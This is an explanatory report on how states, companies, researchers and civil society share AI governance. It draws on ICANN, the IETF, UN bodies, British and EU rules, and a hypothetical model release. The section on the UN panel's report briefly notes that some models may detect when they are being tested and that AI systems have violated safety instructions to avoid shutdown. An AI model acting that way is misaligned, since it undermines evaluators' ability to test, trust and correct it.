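# Governing advanced AI through states, companies, researchers and civil society, with help from AI tools

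## What is multi-stakeholder governance of AI, and why look beyond states?

Multi-stakeholder governance is rule-making or oversight in which groups other than states hold a defined role alongside governments. In artificial intelligence (AI), those groups are mainly the companies that build the systems, the researchers who study them, technical standards bodies, and civil society. Civil society includes charities, unions, campaign groups and other organisations that belong to neither government nor business. The usual contrast is with multilateral governance, in which states make the rules and other groups may speak but do not decide. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) uses a classic academic definition of multilateralism, the coordination of three or more states under general principles of conduct. That definition does not exclude companies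 from discussions, so the two forms differ in who makes the decisions.

People use "multi-stakeholder" loosely. *Criteria of meaningful stakeholder inclusion in internet governance* objects that organisers have applied the term to a wide range of processes, including some that are not very open or participatory, and that some observers now assume all such processes are undemocratic because some are. The field of AI governance also lacks sharp boundaries. *Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review, counts norms, policies, laws, processes and institutions as part of it, and lists actors including AI companies, chip suppliers, governments, standards organisations, the public and the media.

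A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models that are among the most capable at the time, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. A self-regulatory organisation is an industry-funded body that writes and enforces rules for its members, usually under a public supervisor. FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers, is an example. Critics of such bodies worry about regulatory capture, in which a regulator or auditor comes to serve those it oversees instead of the public, though this can happen to government agencies too. A decision-maker has legitimacy when the people affected by its decisions, including those who lose by them, have reason to accept them.

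AI can be a tool for governance as well as its object. An AI-assisted decision tool is an AI system that summarises, drafts, predicts, mediates or checks for people who make the final decision. A regulator's staff might use one to sort thousands of public comments on a draft rule but still write the rule themselves.

### Four older bodies, and who decides in them

ICANN, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers, is a Californian non-profit that coordinates the internet's domain names and numerical addresses. Its board makes the decisions, and the *Bylaws for Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers* (2022) bar government officials from serving as directors. A nominating committee and several groups of industry, technical and individual users put forward all the directors except the president. Governments have an advisory committee and a non-voting liaison who attends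 board meetings.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes many of the technical standards by which computers exchange data. It has no members and takes no votes. Resnick (2014) explains in *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* that the chair of a working group judges whether there is "rough consensus", meaning that the group has honestly considered each technical objection and has either answered it or found good reason to proceed anyway. Anyone who thinks the chair got it wrong can appeal. Headcounts are not supposed to decide the outcome, so a hundred people in favour and five against might fall short if the five have a serious, unanswered objection. Resnick wrote the document partly because practice had drifted, and majorities were quite often winning without anyone properly considering the minority's objections.

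States make the decisions in the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for civil aviation. An assembly of 193 member states elects a smaller council of states, which adopts international standards. A technical commission supplies proposals to the council.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses climate science but does not make rules. Researchers write its reports, and member governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line.

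Of these four, only ICANN and the IETF let non-state participants decide. A call for "an ICAO for AI" or "an IPCC for AI" is therefore a call for states to govern with expert help. So is a call for the other models that Natorski finds in the academic literature, such as the International Atomic Energy Agency and the physics laboratory CERN. The internet bodies are also an imperfect model for AI. Everybody gains from a single system of internet addresses, and a company that ignores an internet standard mostly cuts itself off, but a company may gain by ignoring a rule that delays a profitable AI release.

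### Consultation, a vote and a veto

A group can have a "role" in governance and still have very little power. ICANN has all three main grades of power, and governments there hold the position that companies and charities usually hold elsewhere.

Governments have a strong form of consultation. The board must take their committee's advice into account. If the committee agrees on advice without any formal objection, the board can reject it only by a vote of at least 60%. The two sides must then try in good faith to find a solution. If they can't, the board gives its reasons and goes ahead.

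Representatives of non-commercial internet users hold six seats on the council that develops policy for generic domain names, such as .com and .org. The council votes in two houses, and an ordinary motion needs a majority in both. The representatives have six of the thirteen votes in their house, so they can lose even when they all vote the same way, but they need only one ally for a majority there.

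The veto belongs to the Empowered Community, which is made up of five of ICANN's constituent groups, including the governments' committee. It replaced the United States government as ICANN's primary overseer in late 2016, according to *Community revolts over ICANN's auction proceeds power grab*, an article on the trade news site Domain Incite. The governments' committee lists nine powers that the Community holds (GAC, 2025), including rejecting the budget, removing the entire board and approving any change to the fundamental bylaws. Domain Incite compares this last power to a US president's veto. A change passes if three groups support it and one objects, but not if three support it and two object, so two groups together can block a change but one alone cannot.

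The Community used this power in the summer of 2026. Empowered Community Administration's *Empowered Community Approval Notice* (2026) certified in July that four groups had approved bylaw changes that the board had adopted in May. Letters published by ICANN show that governments abstained. They also show that the committee for individual internet users petitioned on 1 June to reject a change to the ordinary bylaws, but the attempt had expired by 9 June. Domain Incite was unimpressed with the Community's earlier record, which it summed up as approving board appointments and rubber-stamping budgets. That summary may understate the Community's influence, because a board that knows a veto exists has reason not to propose changes that would provoke one, and such restraint would not appear in the letters.

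### The case for going beyond states, and the replies

People who want to include groups other than states usually argue first that those groups know things governments don't. Frontier developers, for example, know what went into training their models and what internal tests found. Finlay (2026), in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, describes policymakers making consequential decisions without verified measurements or technical standards, and compares this to regulating road safety without crash tests. Finlay heads the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose partners include AI companies. If companies hold the relevant information, rules written without their input will probably not work as intended.

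But a government that needs a company's knowledge does not have to give the company a vote. It can hire specialists, order disclosure or pay for independent tests. Finlay recommends open science that others can challenge and stronger institutes for evaluating AI, which is closer to these measures than to giving industry seats. A company that supplies the facts used to regulate it also has a strong incentive to select those that favor it, which is one way regulatory capture can happen.

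A model trained in one country can reach users, and harm people, in every other country, but Natorski observes that only a few states participate actively and continuously in the most significant international work on governing AI. Companies and campaign groups that operate across borders might represent interests that none of the participating governments cover.

Cross-border effects are primarily a reason for states to cooperate with one another, though, as they did in aviation. Governments created ICAO in 1944 to replace a patchwork of national rules, and Finlay credits it with contributing to the dramatic fall in accident rates since. It's also doubtful that non-state bodies include a wider range of people by default. Taking part seriously in the IETF requires specialist knowledge, money for travel and good English. ICANN also requires its directors to be able to work in English, but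 each of five world regions must have at least one director and none may have more than five, not counting the president.

For AI, the argument for looking beyond states that sounds strongest is speed. Aviation shows how slow agreement between states can be. In October 2016, members of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) signed an amendment to enlarge its council from 36 states to 40. The last of the 128 ratifications it needed came from Ecuador on 12 June 2026, nearly ten years later.

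ICAO uses this process to change its founding treaty, but it makes safety rules differently. After its council adopts a technical standard and sends it to member states, the standard normally takes effect within about three months unless a majority of them register disapproval. States can move fairly quickly if they have agreed beforehand to let a smaller body act and to treat silence as consent. Volunteers, however, can be slow. Resnick describes IETF working groups with polarised views and unresolved issues that keep coming back. Judging by these examples, speed seems to depend more on the decision rule than on whether governments or engineers apply it.

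Another objection to all three arguments is that only states can compel compliance. CIVICUS's *Multistakeholderism*, a critical piece from an alliance of civil society organisations, points out that companies have insisted on keeping their part in multi-stakeholder projects voluntary, and can leave whenever a project stops suiting them. A government can fine a company or ban a product without the company's consent. Legislators can delegate some of this power to a private body, as they do with self-regulatory organisations, but the state can withdraw it.

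Elected governments also have a mandate that other groups, such as companies and charities, lack, because voters chose them and can remove them. This is a serious argument, but it applies less widely internationally than at home. Many of the governments in a UN body did not win a free election, and people affected by a foreign company's AI have no vote in that company's home country. It is hard to tell from the research whether giving other groups seats fixes this problem or makes it worse. *Multistakeholderism Filling the Global Governance Gap* (2019) reviewed about two decades of writing on multi-stakeholder bodies and found that the field still lacked comparisons across issues, large datasets and survey evidence, and needed more work on accountability, legitimacy and who gains or loses.

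### What states have kept for themselves in AI diplomacy

Natorski studied how governments have handled AI in international forums up to mid-2025, using public documents, observation of meetings and some anonymous interviews with officials. Nearly all of these forums invite companies, academics and civil society, but states kept the decisive role in setting the agenda, negotiating the text and carrying it out.

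Japan, Italy and Canada put AI on the agenda of the G7, a group of large advanced economies, during their presidencies between 2016 and 2018. The British, South Korean and French governments likewise led preparations for the AI summits of 2023, 2024 and 2025, and invited everyone else ad hoc.

The evidence is clearest on negotiation. More than 2,000 delegates took part in the first summit on military AI, in The Hague in 2023, but the Dutch government had prepared and negotiated the joint commitment before the summit. Experts, companies and civil society groups joined the preparatory work for the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights. But the United States did not want states' positions to become public, so at its request the states negotiated the most sensitive stage without observers. At UNESCO, the UN's educational and cultural agency, an expert group wrote the preliminary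 draft of a recommendation on AI ethics, and governments then negotiated the final text among themselves.

The G7's 2023 code of conduct for developers of advanced AI lets each jurisdiction apply it in its own way. At the Seoul summit, companies signed a voluntary pledge separate from the declarations that leaders and ministers issued.

All of this is consultation, some of it extensive, but the groups consulted have no vote or veto. Natorski cites civil society organisations among them that said a 2024 UN resolution on AI fell short of a "true multistakeholder model".

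Natorski studied frameworks that governments had mostly set up themselves, so much of the state control in the finding comes from the choice of cases. Formal roles are also a poor measure of influence. A company that has persuaded its home government before the talks open does not need a seat at them, and Natorski leaves this indirect influence for later research. The evidence also predates the first assessment from the UN's scientific panel on AI and the first UN dialogue on AI, both of which Finlay dates to July 2026.

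This record fits awkwardly with the argument that only states can compel, because governments kept the decisions to themselves and then mostly chose not to compel anyone. The commitments that Natorski surveys are mostly not legally binding, with a few exceptions such as the Council of Europe's convention and the European Union's AI Act.

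## Which jobs must be done, and who is best placed to do each?

Governing advanced AI takes several kinds of work, and a group that does one kind well may do another badly. A governance function is one of these jobs. Most proposals cover some or all of the following eight:

- assessing risk: working out what harm AI systems could do and how likely it is
- setting standards: deciding how developers should test and protect their models, and how much risk is acceptable
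- testing models: measuring what a particular model can do and how it behaves
- auditing companies: checking whether a company does what it has promised or what the law requires
- licensing or stopping a release: permitting a company to put a model on the market, or refusing
- reporting incidents: telling somebody outside the company when a model has done harm or nearly done so
- sharing benefits: getting useful AI to people and countries that could not build or afford it
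- settling disputes: deciding who is right when companies, regulators, governments or injured people disagree

Testing and auditing overlap, but a company can test a model thoroughly and still poorly protect its weights, the numbers the model learns in training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model.

### Comparing governments, companies, researchers and civil society

The table compares the four groups on what they know, how independent they are of the companies, what they can legally compel, and how much reason others have to accept their decisions. The last column is a judgement, and some rows are close calls.

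| Function | Knowledge | Independence | Legal power | Legitimacy | Best placed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessing risk | Companies know their own models; researchers can compare across companies | Researchers, unless companies fund them | Matters little, except for making companies disclose | Higher if experts come from many countries | Researchers, with disclosure that governments enforce |
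| Setting standards | Companies and researchers on methods; civil society on who gets hurt | Companies gain from lax rules; governments may favour national firms | Only governments can make a standard binding | Elected governments, above all on how much risk to accept | Governments for limits; researchers and companies for methods |
| Testing models | Companies, then outside testers with good access | Public institutes and outside researchers | Governments can compel access | Testers who publish their results | Public institutes and outside researchers |
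| Auditing companies | Companies hold the records | Weak if the company picks and pays its auditor | Governments can force a company to open its records | Auditors who answer to a public body | Auditors under public supervision |
| Licensing or stopping a release | Companies and testers | Companies want the sale; governments want growth and security | Governments; a company can also hold back its own model | Elected governments, within their own borders | Governments, on testers' evidence |
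| Reporting incidents | Companies see failures first; users and charities see harms that companies miss | Companies have reason to under-report | Governments can require reports and protect whistleblowers | A public body that collects reports from everyone | Companies to report; a public body to collect |
| Sharing benefits | Local governments and charities know the needs; companies know the technology | Companies favour paying customers; donor governments favour allies | Governments can fund, tax and buy | The recipients' own governments and communities | Governments and companies together, with recipients deciding priorities |
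| Settling disputes | Researchers can serve as expert witnesses | Courts and arbitrators | Courts at home; treaties between states | Courts, or arbitrators whom both sides accept | Courts at home; arbitrators under treaty abroad |

Companies know the most about most of these jobs but are also the least independent. Governments hold nearly all the legal power and can use it to get the knowledge they lack. This is a reason to give them the final say over access and release, even though they start out knowing the least.

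Setting standards involves a technical job, measuring whether a model helps someone build a weapon, and a political one, deciding how much of that help a society should tolerate. Companies and researchers will probably do the technical job better than ministers. *Guardrails for growth*, published in November 2026 by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, divides the work similarly. It places decisions about acceptable risk with the UK government, which answers to Parliament, and calls for research, innovation and academic institutions to inform those decisions.

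Civil society doesn't come first in any row, partly because the list of functions leaves out getting problems onto the agenda. Campaigners often do this before anyone assesses or tests anything.

### How two proposals divide the jobs between institutions

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) groups governance functions into four possible international bodies. Five of its eleven authors worked at Google DeepMind or for OpenAI. Its list also has eight functions, but unlike the one above, it includes safety research, building advanced AI and controlling inputs such as chips, and leaves out incident reports and disputes.

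A Commission on Frontier AI would bring experts together to agree on what advanced AI can do and what risks it carries. Ho and colleagues describe it as an intergovernmental body modelled on the IPCC, but they are fairly doubtful about it. The most recent IPCC assessment at the time drew on 14,000 scientific papers, whereas there was little research on the risks of advanced AI. A body with broad political representation might also be unable to reach a useful consensus.

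Ho and colleagues describe an Advanced AI Governance Organization that would set safety standards, help countries apply them, and perhaps monitor compliance. It could be intergovernmental or multi-stakeholder, but they don't specify what votes non-state groups would have in the multi-stakeholder version. The main precedents they name, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization and the International Atomic Energy Agency, are bodies of states. They also expect standard-setting to be slow, especially when it is international and multi-stakeholder, and suggest that small groups of states might have to deal with urgent risks first. This counts against the idea that including more kinds of groups makes governance faster.

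The third body, a Frontier AI Collaborative, would buy or build advanced AI and supply it to countries that lack it. It would be a public-private partnership like Gavi, which negotiates bulk vaccine purchases for poorer countries. If the Collaborative built its own models, it would resemble a jointly owned AI project. Ho and colleagues see two serious obstacles. A general-purpose model that helps a clinic may also help someone make a weapon, and a country gains little from access to a model if it lacks the skills and infrastructure to use it.

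Finally, a CERN-scale AI Safety Project would give leading researchers computing power and access to companies' models. States run CERN, but Ho and colleagues say the Project need not be intergovernmental and should draw on expertise in companies and civil society. Companies might refuse to share such valuable models, and the Project might pull safety researchers away from the developers building the systems.

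Three of the four could therefore give non-state groups a share of control. Oddly, the exception is the Commission, which would only advise. None of the four has explicit power to stop a release. Ho and colleagues treat issuing licences as part of monitoring compliance, which the Governance Organization might or might not do. They suggest, as one incentive, that states could refuse to import AI from countries the Organization has not certified, so states would still impose the sanction.

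The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) starts with the groups and assigns duties to each. The Conference is an international organisation based in Beijing. Academics from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the University of Cambridge led the work, Chinese institutions did most of the writing, and the contributors included people from Alibaba Cloud and Tencent.

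Under this framework, governments write the laws and test and certify high-risk systems. International organisations align national rules and check whether countries keep their commitments. Companies build in safety from the design stage, disclose what their systems do, and accept audits. Researchers test models independently and advise regulators, while civil society and the public say what they value, monitor policy and give feedback.

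The framework also covers two jobs that Ho and colleagues leave open: binding arbitration for disputes among governments, companies, researchers and the public, and an emergency mechanism for suspending dangerous research or halting a deployment. It is vague about who would activate this mechanism. It cites the emergency committee under the World Health Organization's health regulations as a precedent, but that committee only advises the director-general, whose recommendations don't bind states.

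Despite its lists of duties, the framework is closer to multilateral than multi-stakeholder governance. The coordinating platform would sit within the UN and take its mandate from the General Assembly, where only states vote. This would at least bring in more states. According to a UN count cited by the World Internet Conference, 118 of the UN's 193 members took part in none of seven major AI governance initiatives.

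### What twenty jurisdictions have put in place

Both proposals mostly describe bodies that don't exist. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examines what governments had already written down. It defines middle powers as jurisdictions that host no frontier developer but still influence how companies sell and use AI. The sample includes Britain, Japan, the European Union, Kenya and Peru.

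Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched each jurisdiction's laws, guidance, strategies and bills for provisions aimed at general-purpose AI. They looked at four areas: assessing systemic risk; evaluating and verifying models; prohibiting uses or capabilities and detecting breaches; and reporting serious incidents. They worked from the original texts and used AI for much of the extraction, and outside experts checked the results for every jurisdiction. If a complete search found nothing in an area, they recorded an absence, to distinguish countries with no rule from countries nobody had examined.

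The 101 documents reviewed contain 382 provisions. Only 22% of these are in binding law, and the EU and Brazil account for more than half of the binding provisions.

The documents name 144 bodies with a role in governing AI, including ministries, financial supervisors and data protection authorities. Nearly four in five existed before they took on AI work. Only nine are counted as dedicated AI regulators, and five of those are institutes without enforcement powers, such as Britain's AI Security Institute.

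Eleven jurisdictions have a body that evaluates AI, but ten of those bodies have no authority to act on what they find. The exception is the EU's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act, which allows fines for violations.

Testing duties are similarly weak. Of 136 provisions on evaluation and verification, six are in binding law, and two of those six, one in the EU and one in South Korea, apply to the company that built the model. Ninety of the 136 involve self-assessment. Fewer than a quarter of the provisions on risk assessment require anyone to send the result to a named authority, so a company could identify and record a serious danger as the rules require without reporting it to anyone.

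Having few AI regulators is not necessarily a bad sign. A financial supervisor already has power over banks and can get them to follow its guidance on AI without a new law. But it reaches only the firms it supervises, and its reporting rules cover the events their drafters had in mind. Schwab and colleagues point out that an AI failure that causes no data breach, service outage or suspicious payment may not have to be reported.

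Separating testing from enforcement may also be sensible, since a company might be more open with testers who cannot punish it. But most of these jurisdictions have no authority that could stop a developer based on the testers' findings.

The mapping covers what documents require, and practice can differ. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies read a ministry's guidance as an order, although Japan has no binding law in any of the four areas. The sample leaves out the United States and China, where companies build most of the leading models. It also excludes defence and companies' voluntary commitments. Schwab and colleagues chose the jurisdictions deliberately and warn against generalising from them.

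### One hypothetical release, from risk assessment to dispute

Suppose a Californian company has trained a model using 3 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and plans to offer it to customers in Britain and the EU in six weeks. The rules and the disagreements over access in this example are real.

The company first assesses the risks itself. In the EU, this is a legal duty for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, which the AI Act presumes to carry systemic risk. Britain has no equivalent. South Korea's threshold is 10²⁶, so a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would face the EU's duties but fall below South Korea's threshold.

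Next the company compares the results with a safety standard that is largely its own. An EU code of practice sets out detailed measures, but it binds only the companies that sign it. Developers who gave evidence to the British MPs said they would not release unsafe models. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*, the evidence showed that developers use different thresholds and judge for themselves whether they have met them.

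Britain's AI Security Institute then asks to test the model. The company can refuse, because the institute normally gets early access through voluntary agreements with developers (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*).

The American government can also obstruct testing by other countries. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* cites a Politico report, based on anonymous sources, that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British testers until the US government had tested them. In September 2026 the Institute confirmed that no organisation outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 when it was released. In October the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the Institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, after talks with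 the US government and the developers.

In practice, either the company or the American government can therefore block a British test, though the government can only do so informally, by making a request that the company chooses to follow. Private testers such as METR and Apollo Research also need the company's consent. Evaluators have told researchers that access is inconsistent and that they get days rather than weeks to do the work.

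Auditing is the next job, and AI companies don't have to let outsiders do it. British regulators cannot demand independent verification of a company's safety claims. The EU requires a company to test its model but not to bring in a third party.

Suppose the Institute does get access and finds that the model can help an unskilled person attack a hospital's computers. The company disagrees and wants to release the model anyway. The Institute can warn the company and inform ministers, who can appeal to the company. Narayan made such an appeal in October, quoted in Tech.eu's *AI minister calls on AI frontier labs to ramp up safety* (2026): "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system".

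A committee of MPs and peers concluded in September that British regulators have no power to test AI systems before release or to stop the release of one that poses unacceptable risks, ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* reports. So the company is the only party in Britain that can block the release, although several parties can block the test.

The EU does not license general-purpose models either, so the company can launch there without permission. The European Commission, through the AI Office, can then investigate, ask the company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and fine it for refusing. This gives the Commission power to stop a model, but only after launch, and a recall achieves little if the company has published the weights and thousands of people have downloaded them.

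A month later, a criminal uses the model to break into a hospital supplier. In the EU, the company must report a serious incident to the AI Office "without undue delay", though the Act sets no deadline in days. In Britain, Schwab and colleagues found only one operative provision on reporting, which calls for companies to have a reporting procedure but does not oblige them to report anything. If patient records leaked, the supplier would have to tell the data protection regulator. If the supplier caught the attack in time, nobody would have to report it, and other hospitals would get no warning.

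The supplier could go to court, but its contract might make it liable for the costs. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) objects that developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to the businesses that use their systems. No tribunal exists for the other dispute, between the British and American governments over who may test the model, so they would have to settle it through diplomacy.

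As for sharing benefits, the company decides where to sell the model and at what price. A charity or a poorer country's government can object, but neither has a formal way to change the decision.

### What British MPs would change, and a new double veto

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists ten gaps in how Britain governs AI, most of which apply to the invented release. Britain has no definition of acceptable harm, no legal power to access models, no independent verification of safety claims and no requirement for safety evidence before release. It has no compulsory incident reporting and no power to restrict or halt a deployment. The committee also finds weak controls on how companies train models and use them internally, too few safeguards for irreversible releases, inadequate routes to compensation and insufficient protection for whistleblowers.

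The committee gives credit to the AI Security Institute, but notes that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access, disclosure of incidents, or any action when public and company assessments differ. It proposes that ministers decide which risks are acceptable, the Institute supply the technical evidence, and a new regulator enforce the limits. According to the Society for Computers & Law, the regulator would have the power to require independent verification, pause high-risk training and testing, delay or prohibit deployment, and suspend a service whose risks the company cannot control.

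The government had not yet committed to these recommendations. In August Narayan said only that he would consider compulsory testing if it seemed useful, according to ITPro's *Reports*. By October he was promising to legislate "wherever necessary".

In the hospital case, such a regulator could respond to the Institute's finding by delaying the British launch until the company fixed the problem, which would close the gap at the point of release. The company would no longer decide alone whether to launch, and it would need a way to appeal.

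The dispute over access could then become more serious. Suppose the regulator demands independent verification, and the White House asks the company to keep the model from foreign testers. If the company complies, it cannot satisfy the regulator, which must then either waive its rule or keep the model out of Britain. The launch would therefore need the consent of both the British government and the US government, which British voters did not elect.

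This double veto makes a dangerous release less likely, but it can also delay a useful one. Narayan said that advanced AI had helped find and fix more than a thousand weaknesses in British government systems. A country that waits months for the newest models may have to defend itself with older ones than its attackers use. Britain could reduce the delay by accepting American test results, if the Americans shared enough detail for British experts to check them. The committee wants ministers to pursue cooperation on model access and safety assessments during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, and to act at home without waiting for an agreement.

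Even a strong British regulator would have limited reach. The committee acknowledges that American and Chinese firms, outside Britain's jurisdiction, develop most of the leading models. The regulator could order a company to switch off a service for British customers, but if a foreign developer published a model's weights, people in Britain could download and run it without the regulator's approval.

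## What can a forum open to every country achieve?

Most governments, like Britain's, have little control over foreign AI developers. The UN is the obvious place for them to address this together, since every member state has a vote in its General Assembly. In August 2025 the Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which assesses the evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting where governments and other groups discuss how to respond.

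### What the two bodies can and cannot do

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) sets out the panel's founding rules. The panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity and do not represent their governments or employers. They review existing research and publish one report a year, plus shorter briefs on particular themes when they see a need. Their reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so members can describe what a policy has done but should not tell governments to adopt it.

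More than 2,600 people were candidates for the 40 places, according to IT-Online. Three UN bodies reviewed them, the Inquirer reports, and Secretary-General António Guterres then recommended a list for the Assembly to appoint. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer. Tech Policy Press published a warning that this cap could exclude world-class experts, but the cap also spreads the places across 37 countries, with only the United States, China and Germany having two members each.

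The Dialogue lasts up to two days and alternates between Geneva and New York. Companies, researchers and civil society attend alongside ministers, and two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, write a summary. The co-chairs of the second Dialogue, in 2027, must do something harder and hold consultations among governments to agree "common understandings" on the priorities for international AI governance. Other groups can contribute but have no part in the decision, so this is multilateral governance with unusually wide consultation.

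Neither body may deal with military AI, and neither can make binding rules, inspect a company, demand its data or stop a release. They have no dedicated budget and depend on existing UN resources and voluntary donations. In September 2027 governments will review the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement in which they first promised to create both bodies, and the Assembly may then decide whether to continue the two bodies.

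The Assembly adopted these rules without a vote. Less than six months later, in February 2026, the United States insisted on a recorded vote on appointing the panel and lost by 117 to 2, with only Paraguay on its side. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* quotes the American representative calling the two bodies a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the Russian member, who it said helped to run a state-owned bank.

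The General Assembly majority could appoint a panel over the United States' objection because doing so required nothing from the American government. A resolution cannot compel a state to open its companies to foreign testers, so the majority could not gain access to American companies' models by a vote.

### What the panel reported

The panel released its first findings on 1 July 2026, less than five months after its members' terms began. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) centres on what the members call an evidence dilemma. Governments need evidence before making consequential decisions about AI, but by the time they have it, it may be too late to act.

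Companies design most of the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mainly see the results developers choose to share. The tests are also becoming less reliable. A model may have memorised the answers to public tests during training, and some models may detect when they are being tested. In laboratory settings, AI systems have violated their safety instructions to avoid being shut down. AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, are also improving quickly. The panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks the leading systems could complete doubled every four to seven months.

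The members also describe how few organisations control the technology. The United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters, and China has 15%. Private companies produced 91% of notable new models in 2025, so those companies make many of the decisions about safeguards and release. A country can therefore have plenty of access to AI and still be unable to inspect the systems it depends on or adapt them fully to local needs.

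The panel's evidence suggests that local institutions are important to realizing AI's benefits. In India, AI has helped to screen more than 600,000 people for an eye disease caused by diabetes. This saved thousands of them from blindness because an existing care network made sure that patients received treatment. The panel draws a similar lesson from employment, where jobs exposed to AI have declined by roughly 15% in relative terms for American workers aged 22 to 25, while Danish data show almost no effect. That comparison is looser because the American figure covers only that age group.

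The panel's co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. They declined to make policy recommendations because they thought doing so would politicise the panel's work, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a briefing from the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. In practice, the panel comes close to recommending policies by listing measures that "may help", including regional safety institutes, computing credits for local developers and Guterres's proposed Global Fund on AI.

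### What governments and everyone else asked for

Before the first Dialogue, its organisers spent six months consulting governments, companies, researchers and civil society, and received more than 1,500 written submissions. Only governments gave top priority to capacity-building, which means helping countries acquire the computing power, skills and institutions they need to use and govern AI. Most other groups put safety first. More than 500 submissions asked for the process to continue after July.

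These figures come from people who chose to write in, so they don't measure world opinion. A ranking also doesn't show how far apart the groups are. If governments ranked safety a close second, the disagreement might be small.

The obvious reason for governments' choice is that an international agreement on how to test AI models is of limited use to a ministry that cannot test them. Most countries lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. Fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy, according to figures cited by the panel.

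Capacity-building and safety also overlap more than the rankings suggest. The panel found that models produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little digital text, and that safeguards may not fit local patterns of misuse, such as a scam in East Africa that uses mobile money and local languages. Paying for testers who know those languages and payment systems would count as capacity-building and make the models safer.

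### What the first Dialogue produced

The Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), on the European Journal of International Law's blog EJIL: Talk!, reports that more than 4,200 people from nearly 170 states attended. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports over 3,000 participants and 163 countries, with more than 60 ministers. By either count, a large majority of the world's governments came, including many that had taken little part in earlier talks on AI. The United States sent a White House adviser, who spoke about adoption and economic growth.

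The main product was an 18-page summary that the co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, released in September. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four areas in which they saw "emerging convergence":

- AI could do a great deal for development, if countries weigh its risks and build capacity as well as access.
- Gaps in infrastructure, computing power, data and skills determine which countries can develop and govern AI, and closing them will take sustained investment.
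- Developers and governments should respect human rights, and especially protect children, at every stage of an AI system's life.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

Few governments, if any, would openly reject any of these. None of these commits a country to spend money, change a law or test a model. The co-chairs also acknowledged that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance", which are most of what a treaty would have to settle.

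Even the agreement on human rights looks fragile. An analysis on EJIL: Talk! of the statements submitted by delegations found no mention of human rights, dignity or freedom in those from Japan, Türkiye, or the Group of 77 and China, the main negotiating bloc of developing countries. The European Union, Australia and Uruguay all referred explicitly to human rights or human rights law. A delegation can leave a phrase out of a short statement without opposing it, but the analysis concludes that countries are divided over the need for a global approach based on human rights.

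### Can a panel be independent and still have governments accept it?

Scientists lose credibility if governments can edit their conclusions, but governments may ignore a report they had no part in. *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* treats this as the panel's central problem. Its author, Oweke, is a research fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, and previously represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI.

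Those countries wanted governments to have a modest way to guide the panel's administration and a larger role in nominating its experts. Richer countries fiercely opposed giving governments any way to influence the panel, and largely got their way. The IPCC, the climate panel, by contrast, needs governments to approve its summary. Governments cannot easily disown a summary they have approved, but the process is slow. Oweke puts an IPCC cycle at six or seven years, whereas the AI panel has to report every year.

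Before the Assembly settled the design, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) proposed a compromise in which a committee of experts would draft the annual report and a separate advisory council could then review it. The Assembly did not adopt this. It also left out rules of procedure because, according to Oweke, governments could not agree on them. The panel must therefore decide how to choose evidence, review drafts and handle disagreements, and most of its members have little experience of UN procedure.

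Keeping companies at a distance was less controversial, but the panel's membership makes it difficult. Oweke notes that four of the 40 members work primarily for large American technology companies. The nationality cap does little to prevent this, because an American company can employ people of any nationality.

In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) at Umeå University in Sweden point out that the panel names its donors but not how much they gave or on what conditions. The donors are Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund built on technology wealth. The founding rules require members to disclose conflicts of interest when nominated and throughout their terms, but do not require anyone to publish those disclosures, and the researchers found none in the panel's first report. They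 say this is not evidence of capture.

Their complaint about disagreement is more serious. The panel is supposed to document where scientists disagree as well as where they agree, but the report presents a broad consensus and adds only that no member is expected to endorse every point. Forty experts from different fields must disagree about some of it, and a government deciding how much to spend on a risk would want to know whether three or twenty members doubted it.

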